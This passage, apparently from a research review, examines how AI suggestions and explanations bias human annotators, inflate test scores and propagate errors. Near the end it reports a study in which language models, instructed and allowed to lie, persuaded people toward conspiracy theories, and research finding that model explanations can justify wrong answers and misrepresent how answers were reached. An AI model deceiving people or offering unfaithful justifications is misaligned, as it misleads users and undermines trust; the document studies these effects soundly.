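Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested this directly. Their annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and several months of experience. They worked on 360 sentences by learners of English, marking each word's part of speech, the word it depends on grammatically and the type of relation between the two. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch, a second reviewed those labels, a third reviewed the output of a program called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed the output of another program, RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. For every word, they had to remove a mark on the form or write after it, which was meant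 to keep them from passing over labels without thinking.

This gave Berzak and colleagues three sets of finished labels for the same sentences, and they scored both programs against each set. The scores below show how often a program got both the dependency and its type right:

| Labels used as the correct answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person, then reviewed** | 82.3% | 82.1% |
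| **Turbo's output, then reviewed** | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| **RBG's output, then reviewed** | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs scored almost equally against the labels that people had written. When they were scored against corrected program output, each program easily beat the other on the labels that had started as its own. Both programs also scored higher on each other's corrected output than on the human labels, because they shared some errors that the reviewers had accepted. Scoring a program against its own corrected output removed about 36% of its apparent errors, averaged over the two programs, although the program had not changed.

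The fifth student then judged the places where the sets disagreed, without knowing where each label came from. The human labels were preferred over Turbo's corrected ones in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label, and over RBG's in 57% to 61%. This suggests that the reviewers were accepting real mistakes, not just different but equally good analyses. The comparison is a little unfair to the programs, since two people had worked on each human-labelled sentence and only one on each program-labelled sentence. The extra reader might explain some of the difference in quality, but not why the winning program changed with the starting labels. Trust in a program can't explain that change either, because the reviewers didn't know the source of the labels.

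### Suggestions from a language model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task more subjective than applying grammar rules, with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, people read 200 passages from conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes appeared in each. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. Five people read each passage in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

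The suggestions saved no time: people took an average of 54 seconds per passage without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. Some of the increase may have come from an extra question in which assisted annotators rated the suggestions. Even so, suggestions probably save less time here than in grammatical tagging. A program can do most of the slow work of typing a tag for every word, but someone looking for themes still has to read the whole passage, even when the labels are already filled in.

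Without assistance, the annotators' majority vote confirmed 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested. With assistance, it confirmed 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were shown. All five annotators agreed with a suggestion 8% of the time without assistance and 38% of the time when it was already highlighted. Assisted annotators also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

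Unassisted annotators applied one theme, people basing their vaccine decisions on data, to four passages, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department that used the assisted labels would conclude that data mattered much more to these residents than the unassisted labels suggest.

The experiment shows a strong shift towards the model's labels, which is algorithmic bias in annotators as defined here, but it can't show how many of these changes were errors. People working alone often disagreed about the themes, so GPT-4's labels may sometimes have included themes they had missed. Assisted annotators also did no worse on test questions with clear answers, which suggests that they were still reading.

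Beck and colleagues planted errors in the suggested figures in their greenhouse gas experiment, so they could count how many participants caught. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% when they had to apply one of the task's definitions to see that a figure was wrong. In one case the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of people accepted it. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so most of them apparently did not sense a problem and slow down.

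Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so it doesn't isolate anchoring, but it does show that effort can have a similar effect. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was no lower. A form that makes agreeing easier than disagreeing will therefore push labels towards the model's suggestions even if nobody finds them persuasive.

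### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A suggested answer can also change whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to give one. Some could also see the answer of a small AI model, chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

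| Experiment (no money at stake) | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **1a: live AI answers on request** | 36% | 6% |
| **1b: recorded AI answers on request** | 44% | 3% |
| **2: as 1b, with confidence ratings** | 17% | 1% |
| **3: as 1b, repeated with new participants** | 32% | 2% |
| **4: AI answers shown automatically** | 35% | 1% |

In the last three experiments, people without AI answered about 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it only 9.2%. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's answer in place of a correct one that they already had or might have found. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have given more wrong answers but about as many right ones. People with AI were nevertheless more confident, averaging 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

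Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants for accuracy, adding 10 cents for a right answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one and giving nothing for declining to answer. These participants asked for the AI's answer less often and were right more often, but they rarely declined. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for paid participants without it.

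Under this rule, answering pays only if one has more than an even chance of being right. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second experiment, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, which implies an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for paid participants without AI. The money made people more careful, but it didn't correct their mistaken belief about how likely the AI was to be right.

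These experiments show how an available answer can affect people when it is nearly always wrong. They don't show how often people would stop saying "I don't know" if the model were right 80% of the time, when many of the extra answers would be correct. The questions were also all of one kind. But the result matters for annotation projects that let people answer "I don't know", as the experiment with angry and happy faces did. If a suggested label turns those responses into confident answers, the project can no longer tell the hard items from the easy ones.

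### From a copied error to a test score

People use annotated labels mainly to test and train models. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 800 right. Annotators accept all 800 correct labels, fix 120 of the 200 wrong ones, and accept the other 80. The finished set then contains 920 correct labels, 120 more than the model got right.

Now suppose that someone uses this set to test the same model. Its answers match the finished labels on the 800 items it got right and on the 80 errors that the annotators accepted, so it appears to be right on 880 items, or 88%. Its real accuracy is still 80%. The score is in fact just the agreement fraction:

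apparent accuracy = a × P(follow | model right) + (1 − a) × P(follow | model wrong)

As before, a is the model's real accuracy. Here the sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Other ways of reviewing the same 1,000 labels, if there are only two possible labels, would give these results:

| What the annotators do | Correct labels in the finished set | Model's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct every error** | 1,000 | 80% |
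| **Accept 80 errors** | 920 | 88% |
| **Accept 80 errors and reject 80 right labels** | 840 | 80% |
| **Accept everything** | 800 | 100% |

The worst set of labels gives the model a perfect score. Even an accurate score can be misleading. The set in the third row contains 160 wrong labels, but the score is accurate because the annotators' two kinds of mistake cancel out. The Prolific participants also made both kinds of mistake, and their labels would have given the film-review model a score of about 82.5%, close to the true 80%.

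Copied errors also distort comparisons between models. A better model might be right on 850 of the same 1,000 items. Suppose it gave the same wrong label as the annotators on 30 of the 80 items where they had accepted one, and the right label on the other 50. Those 50 right answers would be marked as mistakes. Its other 120 errors would fall on correctly labelled items, so it would score 83%, five points below the worse model. Even a perfect model would score only 92%. This is how Turbo and RBG could each score higher than the other on labels that had started as their own.

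Schroeder and colleagues found a similar effect with themes. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the correct labels and adds fewer incorrect ones, up to a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted annotators' labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The researchers say testing a model on labels it has influenced is neither standard nor advisable, but is increasingly likely as more systems rely on people to approve a model's output.

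Having several people review each item helps less when they all see the model's label. Suppose that, without seeing it, each person would mislabel 20% of the 200 items that the model gets wrong, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote of five would be wrong on only about 6%, or 12 items. If they all see the model's label and each accept 40% of the errors, the majority would be wrong on about 32%, or 63 items, even if their decisions were otherwise independent. On a persuasive error that each annotator is more than 50% likely to accept, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single annotator. Agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign of quality, would also go up.

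### What the next model learns

Developers may also use the 1,000 labels to train a new model. The 80 copied errors would then matter more than 80 random mistakes, because a model learns from patterns. If annotators accidentally mislabel a few reviews of every kind, most reviews of each kind still have the right label, and a new model can learn the correct pattern. But suppose the old model labelled 100 negative sarcastic reviews "positive", and annotators accepted 60 of these labels. Most of the sarcastic reviews in the training data would then be labelled "positive", and the new model could learn to treat sarcasm as praise. The more accurate annotator in Fort and Sagot's experiment produced this kind of pattern by repeating the tagging program's confusion of adjectives and participles.

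The new model may be at least as accurate as the old one. Its training labels would be 92% correct, whereas the old model was 80% accurate, and if annotators had corrected 60 of the 100 sarcastic reviews, most of the labels on those reviews would be right. The danger is that annotators correct the obvious errors and miss the ones that are hardest to notice, which then stay in the data from one model to the next. Testing the new model on labels from the same process would hide this problem, because repeating those errors would count as correct.

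Beck and colleagues argue that the errors annotators accept become part of the next generation of models and may grow as the process repeats. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on their participants' labels. There is better evidence for the effect on people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves.

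### When the errors fall on particular groups

Annotators who copy an unfair model's errors also copy its unfairness, but people can add unfairness of their own even when the model meets a common standard of fairness.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Each worker read 25 short profiles of real defendants that included the defendant's race. A randomly chosen group also saw a model's risk score. The model did not use race, and its scores were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often defendants broke the terms of their release.

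Green and Chen compared the two groups' estimates to measure the score's influence on the same scale as the weight of advice. When the score was higher than the average unassisted estimate, workers moved further towards it for black defendants (0.68 of the way) than for white ones (0.54 of the way; p = 0.02). When the score was lower, they moved about equally far (0.61 and 0.60). Workers responded partly to race itself and partly to earlier convictions, which were more common among the black defendants and which the model had already taken into account.

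The difference was small in absolute terms. High scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, and this gap was not statistically clear when Green and Chen compared defendants' averages. Although the scores introduced a new disparity, they also made people more accurate. People who saw the scores wrongly rated 14.8% of harmless defendants as high risk, compared with 17.7% for people who didn't, and the improvement was similar for both races. The model alone did better than either group, at 10.1%.

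Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tried five ways of presenting such a score, including filling in the model's answer on the form in advance. High scores had more influence on estimates for black defendants in all five, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The difference was smallest when people gave their own estimate before seeing the score. Filling in the answer didn't change people's accuracy compared with just showing them the score. Participants in both studies were members of the public, so judges may behave differently.

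People can also resist a model's advice, which doesn't always make decisions fairer. Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, asked 280 people either to decide who should get credit or to predict which convicts would reoffend. Participants judged ten people, saw an AI recommendation for each and could then change their answer. Both versions of the credit model were right on 80% of applicants, but one accepted 60% of men and 20% of women, while the other accepted 40% of each. Participants overrode the recommendations more often when the model's acceptance rates for men and women differed from their own. Overriding could therefore correct an unfair model if the participant began by treating men and women equally, but it could also turn even-handed advice into unequal decisions if the participant began by favouring men.

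Zipperling and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to advice that conflicts with people's own gender bias, but their data also fit a simpler explanation. A person who accepts far more or fewer applicants than the model must disagree with it about some of them, so if she keeps her first answers, she will appear to override it often. The researchers found no significant link in either task between overriding and the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates, which measures gender bias more directly. The experiment shows that making a model fair does not guarantee fair decisions, but it leaves open why people rejected the model's advice.

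### Errors that remain after the model is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a model's errors after they stop using it. They had 169 psychology students classify pictures of imaginary tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half of the students, a sample was positive for a disease if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half if most were light. Some students also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which was right on 50 of the 60 samples but wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells. This error was systematic, like those of an unfair model, but it didn't harm any group of people.

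On the ten samples where the AI's recommendation was wrong, students working without it misclassified an average of 0.7, and students working with it misclassified 2.2. The AI roughly tripled errors on a task students could do well alone, but they still rejected nearly eight of its ten wrong recommendations. In a second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples and then another 25 without assistance. Those who had worked with the AI on the first 60 kept making its errors on the last 25.

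One likely reason is that nobody told the participants the right answers, so they may have treated the AI's labels as examples to learn from. People also seem to learn from a model when it is right, which can be useful. In Green and Chen's second study, people who repeatedly saw an accurate risk score made better estimates on new cases, even before they saw the scores for those cases.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, later tested whether warnings could prevent this. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. But people who received the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

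Hiding the model's suggestions may therefore not be enough to get independent labels. Annotators who have spent weeks correcting a model may have picked up some of its labeling tendencies, so the labels used to test it should come from people who have never worked with it.

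## Why an explanation makes a wrong answer easier to accept

Annotators sometimes accept a wrong label even when it comes without an explanation, partly because of anchoring. In several experiments, adding an explanation made people more willing to accept wrong answers. On average, explanations have improved people's decisions very little, although seeing the reasons for a label should make it easier to notice when the label is wrong.

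Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) In the most relevant comparison, all 7,706 participants saw a model's prediction, in some studies with a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. Those who saw explanations were 0.09 standard deviations more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those without one. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, as in the used-car experiment described below, the gain is about one percentage point, or an average of half a review more judged correctly in a batch of 50.

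Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that faults in its design or reporting distorted the result. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Four years earlier, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had also estimated the effect at 0.07, but less precisely, with only 999 observations and an interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

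The prediction itself seems to help much more than the explanation. People who saw both a prediction and an explanation outperformed people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations. Haag found no clear difference between explanations that show which features mattered, those that give similar examples and those that describe what would have changed the prediction.

Explanations can change people's answers even when their average effect on accuracy is close to zero. If people accept more right answers and also more wrong ones, the gains and losses will partly cancel out.

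### Following more without judging better

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how this can happen. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, using photographs and specifications from real listings. An AI system gave each participant an overall recommendation, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw separate judgements based only on the photographs and only on the specifications, some saw reasons in ordinary language, and some saw both kinds of addition.

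| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| **With breakdown** | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points |
| **With reasons** | 63.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points |
| **With both** | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

The share of correct decisions, which the researchers call "appropriate reliance", rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as the screen became fuller. This score can rise because people become more willing to follow advice of any quality, or because their discrimination improves, meaning that they follow right advice more often than wrong advice by a wider margin. The last column shows that this margin hardly changed, so the higher score is weak evidence that people were learning when to believe the AI.

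Because the AI was right three times out of four, greater willingness was enough to raise the score. If people follow all advice k percentage points more often, their accuracy changes by

0.75k − 0.25k = 0.5k

People followed the AI about 9.3 percentage points more often with the fullest screen than with the simplest one. An increase of that size, applied equally to right and wrong advice, would have raised accuracy by 4.65 points, and the actual gain was 5.1. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from a greater willingness to follow the AI. If the model had been right less than half the time, the same change in behaviour would have made people less accurate.

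Even with the fullest screen, participants scored below the 75% they would have reached by copying the AI every time. They overrode its advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and the advice was right in about two-thirds of those cases.

The experiment showed no sign that explanations made people much better at telling right advice from wrong, as their designers hope, though it can't rule out a small improvement. The four groups differed clearly in how they treated right advice (p = 0.0008), but their differences on wrong advice could have been due to chance (p = 0.218), partly because there was only a third as much wrong advice to judge.

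Researchers have proposed several reasons for these effects. If an explanation makes the model look competent, or draws attention to the evidence for its answer, people will accept more wrong answers than they would without it. If an explanation takes too much effort to check, or gives people no way to check the answer, they will miss the same errors they would have missed without it.

### An explanation as a sign of competence

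A person may reason that a model is probably competent if it can justify its answer. If so, the presence of an explanation would matter more than its content.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on this question, with 1,626 participants. Each participant judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the law school admission test. Earlier studies had often used models far more accurate than their participants, who could improve just by copying the model. Bansal and colleagues instead chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone, with the model scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law school questions. They also offered extra money for scores that nobody could reach by copying the model.

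Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% for people who saw the answer and score, and 88% for people who also saw highlights supporting the answer. The difference between 89% and 88% was not statistically significant, and explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

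On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations of the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference not visible in the totals. This would fit with people treating explanations as a general sign that the model is competent. The quality of the highlights also seemed to have little effect on accuracy. More participants found the explanations useful when one of the researchers picked the most convincing passages by hand than when LIME chose the words, but their answers were no more accurate.

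The same results would appear, however, if people had read the highlighted passages and found them convincing. Separating the two possibilities requires explanations that contain no useful information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested such explanations, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites it as evidence that they can increase trust. That supports the account as far as trust is concerned, but people who trust a system more do not always accept more of its wrong answers.

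The used-car experiment comes closer to testing behaviour. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its judgements from the photographs and the specifications agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right. Yet when the judgements agreed, showing the breakdown made people follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the judgements disagreed, showing it changed almost nothing. People apparently took agreement as confirmation, as they might if two friends had separately given the same opinion, even though both judgements came from the same underlying model.

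The book review results are harder to explain this way. Highlights supporting the model's answer improved people's accuracy on the reviews by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary. They saw the correct answer after every review, and most of the model's mistakes were on books that people found easy to judge. Among participants who described their approach, about 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% of those answering law school questions. If people take an explanation as a sign of competence, a few obvious mistakes may be enough to undo that impression. Annotators who aren't shown the correct answers have less chance to learn to be wary.

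### Attention to the evidence for one answer

Highlights could also mislead people who have no opinion of the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The model labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are indeed positive, but a reader who concentrates on them may give the ending too little weight.

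If explanations mislead people by showing evidence only for the model's answer, highlighting evidence for both answers should reduce the problem. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a pilot with 150 people and 50 beer reviews. When the model was wrong, highlighting words for its answer alone made people somewhat less accurate. The effect was weaker when words for the other answer were also highlighted, in a second colour, but highlighting both also helped less when the model was right.

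The researchers then tried to combine the benefits of both approaches by highlighting the opposing evidence only when the model's confidence was below about 89%. People agreed with these uncertain predictions less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve, partly because the model was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set where it was less confident. The opposing evidence gave people a reason to doubt the model but no reliable way to tell when it was wrong.

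Schmidt and Biessmann's 2019 film-review experiment provides stronger support for the attention account. Highlights moved workers' labels towards the model's even though the workers didn't know there was a model and so couldn't have judged its competence.

Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants also described using highlights in a way that would have this effect. Of those who had seen explanations, 9% said they used them to skim the text and 5% to check the model's reasoning. Haag describes a similar effect in research by Bauer and colleagues on investment decisions. Explanations changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information, and their decisions sometimes got worse.

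Showing highlights for both answers instead of one also makes the model seem less certain, and people may have agreed with it less for that reason. This makes the comparison between the two displays less conclusive. Separating the effect of perceived uncertainty from the effect of reading the highlights would require evidence of what people read, such as recordings of their eye movements.

### The effort of checking

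*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is often a choice about effort. A person can accept the model's answer, do the task alone or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort. People weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, though not always consciously, and checking is worthwhile only if the benefit is greater.

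Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and checking its answer always leads to the right one. Checking then adds 20% of the reward on average. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking adds 10 cents, which may be worth a few seconds of work. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking adds 0.2 cents, and it makes sense for almost anyone to accept the model's answer. An explanation can change this decision only by making checking easier.

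Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot. The explanation was a line showing the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

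Drawing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, 50-by-50 mazes. At that size, following the line took much less time and effort than solving the maze alone. The researchers then gave other participants the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the drawing but was tedious to follow, and people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation.

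When the line turned blue after passing through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The sample was small, but the result shows that overreliance can disappear when a mistake is obvious. In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

These results count against the idea that any explanation will make a model look competent, because the list of directions did not increase overreliance. But participants had practised with the AI beforehand and found out when it was wrong, which may have made them less easily swayed by explanations. The explanations also made errors unusually easy to see, since a mistake could appear as a line going through a wall. Highlighted words in a film review give no such obvious sign, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend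 to explanations of that kind.

According to the effort account, explanations should change little in most annotation work. Bansal and colleagues' participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a beer or book review. To check whether a few highlighted words represent a review fairly, an annotator has to read the review, and by then she has done the task, so the highlights don't help her catch errors. But they didn't make checking any harder either, so the effort account doesn't explain why people who saw them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the model's answer and confidence.

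### Whether an explanation can settle the question

Fok and Weld, who were also among Bansal's co-authors, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A justification that the model generated afterwards would be as useful as a true account of how it reached the answer, if it let someone confirm that the answer was right.

They compare good explanations to the solutions of certain hard problems in computer science, which may take a very long time to find but only a moment to check. Mazes are like this, and so are some factual questions. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the model highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. The highlights in the film review look the same but aren't enough to confirm the model's answer, because the rest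 of the text may outweigh them.

Verification can make even a poor model useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time has help from a model that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. She accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise solves the problem herself, which gives her an expected accuracy of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

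Without a way to verify the answers, she would do best to ignore the model.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and mark whether the explanations let people verify the model's answer and whether people with the model's help outperformed both the model alone and people alone. In 21 of the tasks, the explanations didn't allow verification and people with the model's help didn't outperform both. In five, including the mazes, the explanations allowed verification and people with the model's help outperformed both. In the other three, two of which were Bansal and colleagues' tasks, they outperformed both without being able to verify the answer from the explanations, but they also did so when they were shown no explanations.

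The pattern is striking, but weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. The tasks also differ in many other ways. For example, a maze has a definite answer that anyone can recognise, but no explanation lets anyone verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime.

Highlights can sometimes expose a bad reason, as when they showed that the film-review model had missed a negation. Fok and Weld explain why this seldom helps much. A model is often wrong for reasons that look sensible, as with the praise for the special effects. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who rejects the answer because of the explanation may lose a correct label. Even if she is right to reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

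The verification and effort accounts agree about most cases, since an explanation that takes an hour to check is little more useful than one that can't be checked at all. But effort must matter too, because the list of directions through the maze could be fully verified and still didn't help. The accounts differ on whether a reward should help. If effort is the main obstacle, a large enough reward should lead people to catch more errors, but if the explanation contains nothing that could settle the question, people who try harder will still have to rely on their own judgement. The reward worked in the mazes, where people could check the answer. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the chance to double their hourly pay did not protect people from the model's mistakes. The tasks differed in other respects, but the contrast fits Fok and Weld's argument.

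Fok and Weld also question whether accepting a wrong answer is always a failure. They distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the model turns out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person had good reason to expect the model to do better than she would. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly in following a model that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the model is wrong. They prefer the second standard because a person can apply it before she knows the answer. The first still matters for annotation, because a wrong label does the same damage to the data even if the annotator had excellent reasons for accepting it.

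### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) put highlights to what should have been an easy test. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

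Participants began with two patients and no AI. The next six patients came with a model's predictions. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), half of these predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. It was unfair in the sense used here because its errors fell on older people. A randomly chosen group also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model.

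| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 73.0% | |
| **Standard model** | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| **Standard model with highlights** | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| **Biased model with highlights** | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians far more than the standard ones helped them. Highlights recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the highlights showed the model using irrelevant information, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. Clinicians know that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, so these highlights should have been a clear warning.

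Clinicians who saw the highlights did slightly better with the biased model than those who saw only its predictions. They should have done worse if explanations make people accept wrong answers by making the model look competent. The result is easier to reconcile with the attention account, because highlighted bones, unlike praise in a film review, aren't evidence for the wrong answer. Effort alone is also not a convincing explanation, since a glance is enough to see that a highlight lies outside the lungs.

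The verification account fits best, though not perfectly. A highlight in the wrong place discredits the model's reason but doesn't show what is wrong with the patient, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis. But Fok and Weld use a highlight outside the lung as an example of an explanation that should raise concern. If clinicians had noticed the warning and returned to their own judgement, their accuracy should have risen to about 73%. It stayed about nine points lower, so many of them either missed the warning or didn't act on it.

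The standard model's results also leave little room for a large benefit there. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of research on medical images, describes a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when highlights were added, but the last increase was not significant.

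Nearly all the graduate students in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment recognised a bad reason, but they knew machine learning and the researchers had asked them how the model worked. Annotators are in a position much closer to that of Jabbour and colleagues' participants, who were trying to diagnose a patient. Annotators also have to decide on a label, and usually nobody asks them what the highlighted words show about the model.

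## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a label in prose. For a film review, it might write that the reviewer complains about the ending but still recommends the film, so the label should be "positive". This explanation gives an annotator more to check than highlighted words do, because its statements may be false or contradict one another. It also reads as though someone who understood the review had written it, even when the label is wrong.

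### A case for either answer

A highlighting method can only pick out words already in the review, but a language model can add statements of its own, including false ones, and use them to support opposite conclusions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia and asked it to explain why a claim was true, and also why the same claim was false. One claim wrongly placed the baseball manager Joe Torre third in the all-time ranking for wins. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia as evidence both in its supporting paragraph, which repeated that he was third, and in its opposing paragraph, which correctly put him fifth.

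In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing against the conspiracy theories was not consistently more effective than arguing for them. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs. A model that gives annotators reasons for a wrong label is also arguing for something false, even though nobody told it to lie.

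### Whether the reasons describe how the model reached its answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation behind the model's output, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its decision, and may give people unjustified confidence in it. LIME's highlights come from running the classifier many times and recording what changes its output, but a language model generates its justification as it does any other text, with no guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones.

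A language model can justify an answer it did not reach itself. For the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a question together with an answer and asked why that answer was correct. They did this twice for every question, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. These explanations could not describe how ChatGPT had reached the answer, because the researchers had chosen it. Yet they were similar in nature to what ChatGPT wrote when it was simply asked the question, so a reader would have no obvious way to tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues also cite recent research showing that language models' explanations are often unfaithful to how the models reach their answers, and point out that even developers find faithfulness extremely hard to judge.

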